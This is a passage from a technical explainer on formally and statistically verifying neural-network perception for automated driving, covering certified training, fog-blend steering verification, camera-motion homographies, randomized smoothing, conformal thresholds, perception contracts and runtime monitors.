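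L_attack is the error on the worst altered image that a quick search can find. L_bound is the worst error that interval arithmetic can't rule out. Raising κ, which lies between 0 and 1, generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. Interval bounds are often far too pessimistic, so this kind of training can suppress useful features.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and tried to verify each on 10,000 test images. The certified figures in the table are the percentages of images that the network classified correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness within 1,000 seconds.

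| Image set and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
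| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary networks can classify well over 90% of them correctly. Training a network to withstand pixel changes of two grey levels lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs to about 84%, and training for eight lowers it to 57%. A carmaker would not accept a similar loss in a pedestrian detector, because the car would miss more people in unaltered images. Detecting pedestrians is a different task, so these figures don't predict how large the loss would be.

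The two networks trained for changes of two grey levels also show why a certified percentage can be misleading. The wide network has a lower certified percentage than the standard one, 60.3% against 66.0%, but verification timed out on it more often. Its true figure could be as high as 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network, so it may be just as robust but harder to verify.

### The random seed

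A network's weights also depend on the random seed, a number that determines, for example, the starting weights and the order of the training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points.

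The networks' certified robustness varied widely. Le and Cao tried to verify each network on 100 images, with a limit of five minutes per image. At a permitted change of 0.007, they certified an average of 54% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The standard deviation was smaller for networks that recognise Mars frost, but still reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. None of the improvements exceeded 10 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals.

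A maker can train several networks from different seeds and release the one with the best result, and a proof about that network remains valid regardless of the others. Le and Cao object that the network's advantage may not extend to other images. They tested this by dividing the 100 images into halves and comparing how the networks ranked on each. The results on the two halves were strongly correlated for digits, but the correlation fell as low as 0.31 for Mars frost, so a network that did well on one half often did no better than average on the other.

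The ten networks shared one small design, and Le and Cao had not trained them for certifiability, so networks trained with bounds may vary less. Some of the variation may also reflect how hard each network is to verify rather than how robust it is, because an image that times out doesn't count as certified. The finding still matters for software updates. If a carmaker retrains its detector and gets the same accuracy as before, the share of images it can certify might fall by half, and an accuracy test would not reveal the change.

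### Are small pixel changes worth certifying?

Researchers disagree about how much any of this would improve safety. Supporters point out that real images contain sensor noise, and that a network whose answer changes because of an invisible difference is relying on something other than a pedestrian's shape. The traffic-sign networks had this weakness despite their high accuracy. Pixel changes also give engineers a precise specification for any image, so they can run the same check on every release. If an attacker can alter the camera's digital signal, small worst-case changes directly model the threat.

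Critics reply that sensor noise is very unlikely to form the worst possible pattern. If a node adds up all 8,112 inputs with equal weight, changing every input by ε in the same direction changes the sum by 8,112ε. If each input changes by ε in a random direction, the sum typically changes by only about 90ε, which is ε times the square root of 8,112. A network can therefore fail a worst-case test and still be very reliable under ordinary noise. Engineers who use certified training to pass the test may give up accuracy to protect against patterns that the car will never encounter.

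Critics also object that the most important failures lie outside these input sets. For example, unfamiliar clothing probably made SMIRK reject the construction worker, and small pixel changes don't cover that. In 2026, the best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems in a competition benchmark based on camera movement, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

The critics are right that a certificate for small pixel changes is weak evidence that a detector will find pedestrians on the road, and accuracy on varied, realistic images should count for much more. But a failed check is still useful. If a solver can make the detector miss a clearly visible pedestrian by changing each pixel by one grey level, engineers should want to know why, even if that exact pattern never occurs in real driving.

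Solvers can handle more than pixel changes. One benchmark places a second network in front of a digit classifier to produce realistic distortions, in this case slanted digits. Its designers chose such distortions because they are of practical interest and researchers have studied them less than pixel changes. Solvers search over the few numbers that control the distortion instead of over every pixel. Several solved all 72 of these problems in both years, although each picture showed only one handwritten digit.

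## A steering network verified against fog, darkness and low sun

Fog changes nearly every pixel in a camera image, but a single number can describe its thickness. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher of Western Michigan University used this idea to verify four small end-to-end steering networks against fog, night and low sun. Because the networks steer the car, the specification concerns whether it stays in its lane rather than whether it detects something.

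The researchers worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a highway loop and on an arterial road with tighter bends. The simulated car is a Tesla Model 3 from CARLA's standard library, so the results are not evidence about Tesla's own software. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions alone (clear-trained) and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun (mixed-trained).

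The researchers first trained a larger teacher network to imitate a conventional controller that follows the route. Whenever the network steered the car out of position, the controller supplied the correct steering, and they added that example to the training data. They then trained small student networks to copy the teacher, and verified only the students. The two highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The two arterial students, which needed larger images to drive well, have 50,944 and 101,888.

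### One variable instead of 7,056

For each position along the route, the simulator produces one clear image and one with the full disturbance. The input set consists of every blend of the two:

*x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.*

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the clear image and 0.6 in fog, its brightness at s = 0.5 is 0.4. Every other pixel is also halfway between its clear and foggy brightness at that value of s.

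The researchers used the CARLA simulator because the two images must come from exactly the same camera position. They tried a set of real photographs that pairs bad weather with clear weather, but the paired photographs came from separate drives, so the viewpoint changed too. They left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random.

The highway networks take a colour image of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. The blend excludes images that no camera could take, which would make up almost the entire input set if each number could vary independently by as much as fog changes it.

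Having one variable also makes the calculation easier. Every weighted sum of pixels in the first layer has the form a + bs, so the verifier can compute its range exactly, and each ReLU in that layer switches on or off at most once as s increases. Later layers need approximations. The researchers used CROWN, the linear-bound method behind α,β-CROWN, and tightened its bounds by splitting the range of s into 16 pieces. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% over the limit. Splitting would be impractical if the 7,056 pixels varied independently, because halving each pixel's range would create 2^7056 pieces.

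### How much steering error fits in the lane

The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car is 2.164 m wide, which leaves 0.668 m on each side of a centred car. The researchers converted this margin into a steering limit with a simple model of a car's motion:

1. At speed v, a small steering error Δδ makes a car with wheelbase L turn at a rate of vΔδ/L.
2. After t seconds, the car's heading is off by vΔδt/L.
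3. The car therefore moves sideways at v²Δδt/L.
4. Over T seconds, it drifts by v²T²Δδ/2L.

The simulated car travels at 8.94 m/s (20 mph) and has a wheelbase of 3.005 m. If the error lasts 1.85 s, the drift reaches 0.668 m when

*Δδ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°.*

The steering limit is 70°, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120 of full steering.

This tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 mph, an error of the same duration could be at most about 0.09°, so the "highway" result comes from a much easier task than highway driving.

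The 1.85 s, the study's only fitted constant, represents how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The researchers set it by finding the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane during the highway laps, and they used the same value for the arterial road.

### Why they averaged the error

At each sampled position p, the verifier bounds the deviation Δ_p, which is how far the disturbance moves the steering from the same network's output on the clear image. A network passes if

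*|Δ₁(s₁) + … + Δ_P(s_P)| / P ≤ 0.0120*

for every choice of strengths, which can differ from one position to the next.

The researchers first tested the worst single frame, but this rejected networks that drove well. An error that reverses within a few frames barely moves the car, while a steady bias to one side pushes it out of its lane. Averaging across frames keeps the steady bias and removes most of the brief errors.

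Averaging can also hide errors that matter. The arterial route has 133 sampled positions, 1.6 s apart. Suppose the deviation is five times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and zero everywhere else. If nothing corrected the car between those two positions, it would drift about 2.5 m, far out of its lane, but the route's average would rise by only 0.075 of the tolerance. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another.

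The method also does not count errors the network already makes in clear conditions, because it uses the clear image as its baseline. The tolerance is based on having the whole 0.668 m (2.19 ft) available, but the mixed-trained arterial network strayed up to 1.30 ft from the centre of the lane even in clear conditions.

Finding the worst combination of ten strengths at each of 133 positions would take a computer only 1,330 runs of the network. Each strength affects only one term in the average, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each position. *Testing Between the Test Cases* stresses that there are 10^133 combinations, too many for anyone to drive or sample, which makes the problem look harder than it is. The proof adds coverage of all the strengths between those ten.

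### What the verifier got right

The table compares the verdicts with three simulated laps for each case. It leaves out clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Network | Condition | Highway: driving | Highway: verifier | Arterial: driving | Arterial: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained | Fog | Stayed in lane | Certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| Clear-trained | Night | Left lane | Not certified | Left lane | Not certified |
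| Clear-trained | Low sun | Left lane | Not certified | Left lane | Not certified |
| Mixed-trained | Fog | Stayed in lane | Certified | Stayed in lane | Not certified |
| Mixed-trained | Night | Stayed in lane | Certified | Stayed in lane | Not certified |
| Mixed-trained | Low sun | Stayed in lane | Certified | Stayed in lane | Certified |

All six highway verdicts match what happened in the driving. The researchers fitted the 1.85 s to the same road, which explains some of that agreement, although the verdicts don't depend on the exact figure. The arterial road is a fairer test, and four of its six verdicts match.

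Both mismatches are cautious, in that the mixed-trained network was not certified for fog or night even though it stayed in its lane in both. The researchers found patterns of changing strength that pushed its average deviation to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. The network really produces these outputs, so a better solver would not have certified it either. However, each simulated lap applies a single strength along the whole route, and no single strength breaks the limit. Real fog does vary along a road, but it is unlikely to follow the one pattern that always pushes the steering the same way.

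A certificate doesn't imply a comfortable margin. In low sun, the arterial network was certified even though it strayed 2.19 ft from the centre of the lane, the entire margin. At night, the verifier did not certify the same network, although it strayed only 1.00 ft.

### The bias at s = 0.41

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average deviation was higher in lighter fog than in full-strength fog. It was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength, which would pass, but 1.01 at s = 0.41, just over the limit. In low sun the difference was larger, with 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. A verifier that checked only the full-strength images would have certified the network in both conditions.

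A network's error doesn't have to grow steadily as fog thickens, because ReLUs switch on and off along the way. Suppose one part of a network steers further left as s increases, and another part starts to counteract it at s = 0.4:

*bias = 2.5s − 3 ReLU(s − 0.4)*

The bias starts at 0, rises to 1.0 at s = 0.4 and falls to 0.7 at s = 1. Checking only the two ends would miss the peak.

The intermediate peaks don't fully explain why the car left its lane, although the researchers use them to do so. The car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated bias was within the tolerance, and a peak at s = 0.41 can't cause a failure at s = 1. The explanation has the same problem for the clear-trained network in low sun on the highway, where no single strength exceeded the tolerance. The average may have hidden large errors at particular bends, or the car may have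 drifted to positions whose images the verification didn't cover. The verdicts were correct, but in these three cases they depended on strengths that the car didn't encounter on its laps.

The figure of 1.01 would also fall to about 1.00 if the fitted time were 1.84 s instead of 1.85 s, because the calculated ratio grows with the square of that time. The low-sun peak, by contrast, would still be 1.23 with a time of 1.5 s, roughly how long human drivers take to react to a surprise.

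Nobody has yet driven the network at these intermediate strengths, which the researchers leave for future work. The fog in such a test may not look like the blend, because in the standard formula for fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If full fog leaves 64% of the contrast of a nearby lane marking and 4% of one about seven times as far away, fog half as dense would leave 80% and 20%, the square roots of those figures. A blend that gives the nearby marking 80% would give the distant one 47%, so the road would be visible much further ahead than in real thin fog. Blends of day and night are even less realistic, because CARLA switches on the headlights at night, so the halfway image shows a half-bright headlight beam on a road in half daylight.

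The researchers had tried to generate fog with that standard formula. The images looked fairly similar to CARLA's, but the network reacted to them far more strongly, so a disturbance that looks realistic to a person can still have the wrong effect on the network. Rendering fog at s = 0.41 in the simulator and driving through it would be an easy way to check the blend.

### How far this is from a production car

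The simulated car has one camera and holds a constant speed, so the network never brakes. A conventional controller drives through the arterial road's two intersections, and the researchers exclude those intersections from every measurement. The result covers lane-keeping at 20 mph and doesn't address most of what NHTSA is asking Tesla about fog and glare.

Production networks are much larger and deeper. Using one variable helps with the number of inputs, but approximation errors still build up from layer to layer. In a comparison of networks with the same number of ReLUs, adding depth instead of width made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider.

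Even small networks were hard to train for fog on the arterial road. The researchers trained 16 more mixed-condition networks, using two widths and eight random seeds, and drove 83 laps with them under a stricter test, which none of the networks passed. The researchers attribute this to the road, whose tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. A certificate for one road is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same weather.

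Still, a carmaker could repeat this work on its own networks. It has the weights and probably a simulator that can render the same position in different weather. Each arterial case took only a few minutes on one GPU. The researchers have also published their networks, images and code, so critics can test the averaging rule and the blends.

### Turning camera movement into an input set

Moving the camera shifts the edges in an image, which blending can't reproduce. A blend of two views of a stop sign shows two faint signs instead of one sign halfway between them. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, calculate the intermediate views from geometry. They work at Safe Intelligence and the aircraft developer Joby Aviation, not at a carmaker.

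A homography is the rule that converts one view of a flat surface into another. It moves a point at (u₀, v₀) to a new horizontal position

*u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)*

with a similar formula for the vertical position. The camera's movement determines the nine h values. The denominator produces perspective, making the far edge of a sign look smaller than the near edge. Simple shifts, rotations and stretches of a picture don't need it, and earlier verification methods were largely limited to those.

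To build the input set for a camera that turns sideways by up to 5°, the method handles each pixel separately:

1. For a given angle, it calculates which point in the original photograph the pixel now shows, and estimates the brightness there from the surrounding pixels.
2. As the angle varies, this brightness follows a curve. The method samples the curve and fits straight lines above and below it.
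3. The curve might cross a line between two samples, so the method calculates the largest possible crossing and moves the line by that amount.
4. A verifier called VENUS then tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image within the lines.

The third step relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a curve can change. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.5 at 0° and 0.6 at 1°, and can't change by more than 0.2 per degree. Between those angles it can't exceed (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.65, so a line at 0.65 must lie above the curve.

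Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three sets. The table gives the percentage of images for which VENUS proved that the network's correct answer stays the same.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (up or down), up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
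| Yaw (sideways turn), up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The poor traffic-sign result doesn't show that every sign can fool the networks, because VENUS ran out of time on 178 of the problems. The lines around each pixel's curve also allow some images that no camera position would produce, and a proof may have failed because of one of those. The angles and distances rely on a focal length that the researchers estimated for each set of pictures to make the movements reasonable, not on measurements from a real camera.

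For digits, the certified share fell from 76% for turns of up to 1° to 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. Turning the camera brings into view areas missing from the original photograph, which the method has to fill in. For CIFAR-10 photographs and turns of up to 2.5°, the certified share was 34% when these areas were filled with black and 42% when they were filled with a mirror image of the photograph's edge. More realistic filling made no difference for the traffic signs.

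A more practical test used a network that detects for pilots whether a runway is visible. VENUS certified only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. Nobody had trained this network to be robust, so doing that might raise these figures considerably. A car's camera moves by amounts like these all the time, and a pedestrian detector certified for only 1% of images would provide little evidence for a safety case.

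The method suits signs and lane markings because they are flat. If the camera only rotates, the formula is exact for a scene of any shape, so it could also cover a pedestrian seen by a camera that shakes in its mount. When the car moves forward, however, nearby people shift against the background and reveal whatever was behind them, which a homography can't show. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles scenes with depth by computing bounds on all the images that a three-dimensional model could produce over a continuous range of camera positions. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, instead move each object in the picture separately, but they tested this on simple control problems such as balancing a pole.

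### Verifying a whole braking manoeuvre

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calculates where a simulated car goes during an emergency stop, rather than averaging steering errors as a rough substitute. As in the competition's cGAN benchmark, a small image generator replaces the camera, and the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The generator's inputs are the car's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting, each of which can vary within a range.

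At each time step, the verifier bounds the images the generator can produce, then the braking commands the controller can give in response, then the car's possible next states. The car is safe if it always reaches its goal and never enters an unsafe state, such as a collision. Because the verifier follows each error's effect on the car's motion, an error at one moment can't cancel an unrelated error elsewhere.

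The generator also avoids a weakness of the fog blend, which mixes two extremes to produce the conditions between them. It is trained on simulated images recorded under many conditions, so its medium lighting is based on images with medium lighting. As in the fog study, though, conditions can change freely from one step to the next, so the method may reject a controller because of flickering light that would never occur.

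The verifier divides the possible starting states into small cells and tries to settle each one. It first simulates many runs from the cell to look for a failure, and attempts a proof only if it finds none. On a greyscale version of the braking task with an older image generator, Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell, where the best previous verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, they settled more than 80% using their own generator. Settled cells include those where the car fails, so these percentages don't measure how safe the controller is.

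## Statistical guarantees and perception contracts for larger networks

Solvers slow down as a network grows, and their bounds get looser, because they must account for every neuron. Other methods run the network many times and infer guarantees from its outputs, or check those outputs while the car is moving. These methods work on networks far larger than a solver can handle, but their guarantees are weaker than a proof about the network itself.

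| Method | Access it needs | What it guarantees | Where a maker could use it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Running the network on chosen images, and usually retraining it with noise | A majority vote survives every change up to a certain size, with a stated confidence | Naming traffic signs in small cropped pictures |
| Conformal methods | Running the network and reading its scores | A stated share of cases like the sampled ones stays within a limit | Testing road-labelling networks before release; setting detection thresholds |
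| Perception contracts | Recorded estimates with the true values, and a model of the vehicle | The vehicle stays safe while perception errors stay within a limit | Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control |
| Runtime monitors | Images or outputs, and sometimes internal values | An alarm whenever a defined check fails | Detecting blocked cameras and departures from the ODD |

### Voting over noisy copies

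Randomized smoothing replaces a single decision with a vote. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winner stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).*

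σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the chance for any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's values, rather than the largest change to any one of them.

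Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01. Then

*R = 0.125 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.58.*

The proof works because changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most votes from such a shift. Even for that network, a change of size 0.25 lowers the winner's share only from 99% to 91%. At size 0.58, the share falls to 50% and the winner could change. The proof holds for any network design, so it also covers the attention layers that are difficult for solvers.

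A radius of 0.58 is small for a car's camera. A colour image of 1280 by 960 pixels contains about 3.7 million values. If the permitted change is spread evenly over all of them, each can move by about 0.0003 of the brightness range, or less than a tenth of a grey level. If the change is confined to 100 values, each can move by about 15 grey levels, which is still far less than the change a sticker on a stop sign would cause.

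The same radius allows a larger change to each pixel value in a smaller image. In a cropped traffic sign of 64 by 64 pixels, the largest size in the solver competition, it allows every value to change by 1.3 grey levels. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, which would permit a larger radius. That helps with an object that fills the frame, but probably not with a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels.

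Noise with a σ of 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, so engineers normally have to train the network on noisy images, and its accuracy falls. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With this σ, the vote was correct for 67% of the images, and both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With a σ of 1.0, accuracy fell to 44%, and they could certify 12% at a radius of 3.

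The method also needs many runs of the network, because p₁ must be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to certify a radius with 99.9% confidence, which took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. A maker could do this certification before a release. But the guarantee applies to the vote rather than the original network, so the car would also have to run the network on noisy copies of every frame and take the majority result.

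Voting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, and the software declined to answer 12% of the time. At that speed, eight cameras recording ten frames a second would need 12 seconds of computing for every second of driving. Newer chips are faster, but the car would still need 100 times as much computing as it would for an ordinary classifier. Even when all 100 copies agree, the largest radius they can guarantee at the same confidence is 0.375.

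*RRISE* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by training a second network to estimate the radius in one pass instead of thousands of noisy runs. The estimates closely match the results of full sampling, but to use an estimate as a certificate, engineers would have to show that the second network doesn't overestimate the radius.

Object detection needs a different kind of vote, because noisy copies of an image rarely produce exactly the same box. Researchers have therefore used the median of the outputs, an extension cited in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026). For camera movement, the software can sample camera positions instead of pixel noise, but it then has to project a new image for every position. Hu (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, reduced this computation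 by smoothing over the pixels, and reported a certified accuracy of about 80% using only 30% of the projected images. For small movements, bounding the pixel values with a solver can take less computation than smoothing, according to *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*.

### Sampling changes to one image

Segmentation networks are harder to certify than classifiers because they label every pixel, which means making hundreds of thousands of decisions at once. If engineers certified each pixel of a 720 by 960 image separately, with a 0.1% chance of error each time, they should expect about 690 errors per image. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, avoid this by setting one limit for the whole image:

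1. They draw 8,000 random altered versions of a photograph from the input set and run the network on each.
2. For each version, they record how far the most deviant output lies from its typical value, after scaling the outputs to make them comparable.
3. They sort the 8,000 results and use the second largest as the limit.

They can then state, with 99.7% confidence, that at least 99.9% of all versions drawn in the same way stay within the limit. The limit would be too low only if at most one of the 8,000 draws had landed among the most extreme 0.1% of versions. The probability of that is

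*0.999^8000 + 8000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7999 ≈ 0.003.*

A pixel counts as robust if its original label still has the highest score everywhere within the limit. A single limit can be very loose for a network with millions of outputs, so Hashemi and colleagues compare each output with the closest mixture of up to 4,000 outputs recorded earlier and apply the three steps only to the difference.

They tested a network with 12.5 million parameters on CamVid, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, and the average run time was 18.3 minutes. Another network, with 66 million parameters and images of 1024 by 2048 pixels, took 3.5 minutes, but they used only 921 samples for it and claimed 99% coverage instead of 99.9%. These image sizes are realistic for a car, and the method needs no access to the weights.

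Hashemi and colleagues also compared their sampling method with two versions of randomized smoothing on the larger network. At a radius of 0.82, the smoothing versions left 39% and 28% of pixels undecided, while the sampling method left less than 0.1%. However, smoothing's guarantee covers every change within the radius. The sampling guarantee covers only changes drawn at random and may fail for 0.1% of them, so an attacker would need to find only one of those.

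A maker could use this method today to compare releases of a road-labelling network, provided it reported how it sampled the changes. A sudden rise in undecided pixels after retraining would be worth investigating even if accuracy stayed the same.

### When the road differs from the sample

Engineers can apply the same reasoning to real photographs instead of altered copies. Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled examples to choose a threshold that should give a stated error rate on new ones. This assumes that the examples and the new cases are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same mix of conditions. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that a change in weather, lighting or sensors can break this assumption in a car.

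Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured what happens when it does. They left the object detector YOLOv8x unchanged and adjusted only its confidence threshold, trading misses against false alarms. They wanted the detector to miss no more than 20% of objects on average, so they chose the highest threshold that satisfies

*(n × average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20,*

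where n is the number of calibration images. With 199 images, for example, the measured miss rate has to be at most 19.6%. The small margin allows for the fact that the next image might be worse than the ones in the sample.

With a threshold chosen on clear daytime images, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. A separate threshold for each night-time condition brought the miss rate back to the target, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for them all. On a second set of photographs, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow kept the miss rate below 20%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

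Lowering the threshold can't recover every missed object, because the detector didn't find 11% to 18% of the objects at any usable score. On these images, it therefore couldn't have met a stricter target, such as the 7% miss rate that SMIRK's developers allowed at close range.

The average can also hide a group of cases with a dangerously high error rate. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) stresses that the usual guarantee does not extend to subgroups. A detector could meet a 20% target overall while missing most people in wheelchairs, if the calibration images contained few of them. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, as Taylor and colleagues did for weather, but only if they have thought of the group and have enough images of it.

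The car's software also needs the right threshold for the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators couldn't reliably identify fog. They are developing a rule that needs no weather label and keeps a box if the estimated probability that the object is real is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms a maker would accept to avoid one miss. If λ is 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. But in fog, 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real, so the estimated probabilities were also wrong in weather that the training data didn't represent well.

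Conformal thresholds take little computation and need only the detector's scores, so a maker could start using them immediately. They suit a driver-assistance feature with a narrow ODD better than a driverless service in changeable weather. Either way, the maker should report false alarms along with the miss rate, because a detector could avoid every miss by reporting objects everywhere.

### Limits on how wrong perception may be

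A perception contract states how large an error the rest of the car can tolerate in each situation. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two steps. Engineers check on recorded data whether the network's errors stay within the contract, a property the paper calls conformance. They also prove that the vehicle remains safe whenever the errors stay within it.

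Suppose the contract allows perception to overestimate the gap by at most 10%, and the speeds are known exactly. The car that needed a gap of 40.4 m under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can then start its response when the estimated gap falls to 44.4 m, because the true gap is still at least 44.4/1.1 ≈ 40.4 m. The proof depends only on this error limit and the car's motion, so it would be the same for a network of any size.

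A real contract can be more detailed, such as by setting a tighter limit at short range than at long range. Engineers can also use contracts to choose an ODD. They start with a wide range of conditions, test whether one contract is accurate and safe for all of them, and narrow the range until it is. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that used this method to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing.

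It is difficult to show that a network conforms to its contract, because the contract compares the network's estimate with the true state of the world, and no solver can calculate the true distance to a car from pixels alone. Engineers therefore have to estimate conformance from examples, with the same risk that conditions on the road will differ from those in the sample.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) simulated a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. One network detected the vehicle ahead and another detected the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

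When the controllers received the true distances and positions, all 54 runs were safe. When they used the two networks' estimates instead, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The controllers were therefore adequate, and errors in perception caused the failures.

The researchers then added software to correct the estimates. Since a moving car doesn't know the true state, they used the contract in reverse:

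1. Given the networks' estimate, the software generates a set of true states that could have produced it.
2. It picks the most dangerous state in that set, such as the one closest to the vehicle ahead.
3. The controller acts as if that state were the true one.

The car provably stays safe if the true state is always in the set and any action that is safe in the more dangerous state is also safe in the true one. To generate the sets, the researchers trained a third network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. It was a Bayesian network, which gives a range of answers instead of one.

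The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. These runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car wasn't just driving very slowly. But the generated set contained the true state for only 91.2% of the test data, so at ten checks a second, the proof's main assumption would fail almost once a second on average. Most of those failures would probably be harmless, because the true state might lie just outside the set or be less dangerous than the one chosen, but the proof still doesn't cover the car's whole journey.

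Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining unsafe runs to such failures. Their results suggest that the controller also mattered. Nine of the 12 runs involved one steering method, three involved another and none involved the third, although the roads, weather and perception networks were the same. This may be because some steering methods recover better from a brief error. Changing the controller may sometimes improve safety more than retraining the detector.

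This kind of contract suits quantities such as distance and lane position. A vehicle that the detector misses has no estimated distance, so engineers would need a separate rule for how long a miss may last. A contract for a city street would also have to cover many road users at once, each of whom the detector could miss, locate incorrectly or mistake for something else.

Some researchers replace the fixed limit with measured error rates and calculate the probability that the car ends up in an unsafe state. One study in Mitra and colleagues' survey does this for a car approaching a pedestrian. In the usual model, the chance of an error depends on the current situation but not on earlier errors. This could underestimate the risk for a detector like SMIRK's, whose misses are likely to come in runs.

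### What runtime monitors can miss

A runtime monitor is meant to detect when perception becomes unreliable while the car is moving. Some monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, as SMIRK's autoencoder does. Others check whether the network's internal values fall within a recorded range, or whether its outputs are consistent with each other. Waymo's onboard layer checks the planned path instead.

None of these monitors can compare perception with the truth, because the car doesn't have access to it. Mitra and colleagues describe a way to get a guarantee without it, developed for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. Researchers assumed that perception could make any mistake, and worked out which sequences of position estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. A monitor can check for these sequences using only the network's outputs. The monitor may reject many harmless sequences, so the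 researchers also calculated how restrictive it would be.

A more ambitious monitor would run a proof for every image. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, proposed bounding the perception error for the current image and then calculating every position the vehicle could reach in the next few moments. They tested the two steps separately, and the perception test used a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Their method also assumes that perception is exact when nothing disturbs the image, which in a car would leave out many of the mistakes a monitor is supposed to catch.

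Monitors for unfamiliar inputs are easier to deploy, but they don't check whether the network's answer is correct. A network can miss a pedestrian in an ordinary scene, where the monitor has nothing unfamiliar to flag. A monitor can also reject a correct detection, as SMIRK's did with the construction worker. SMIRK's monitor also can't reveal a person for whom the detector has drawn no box.

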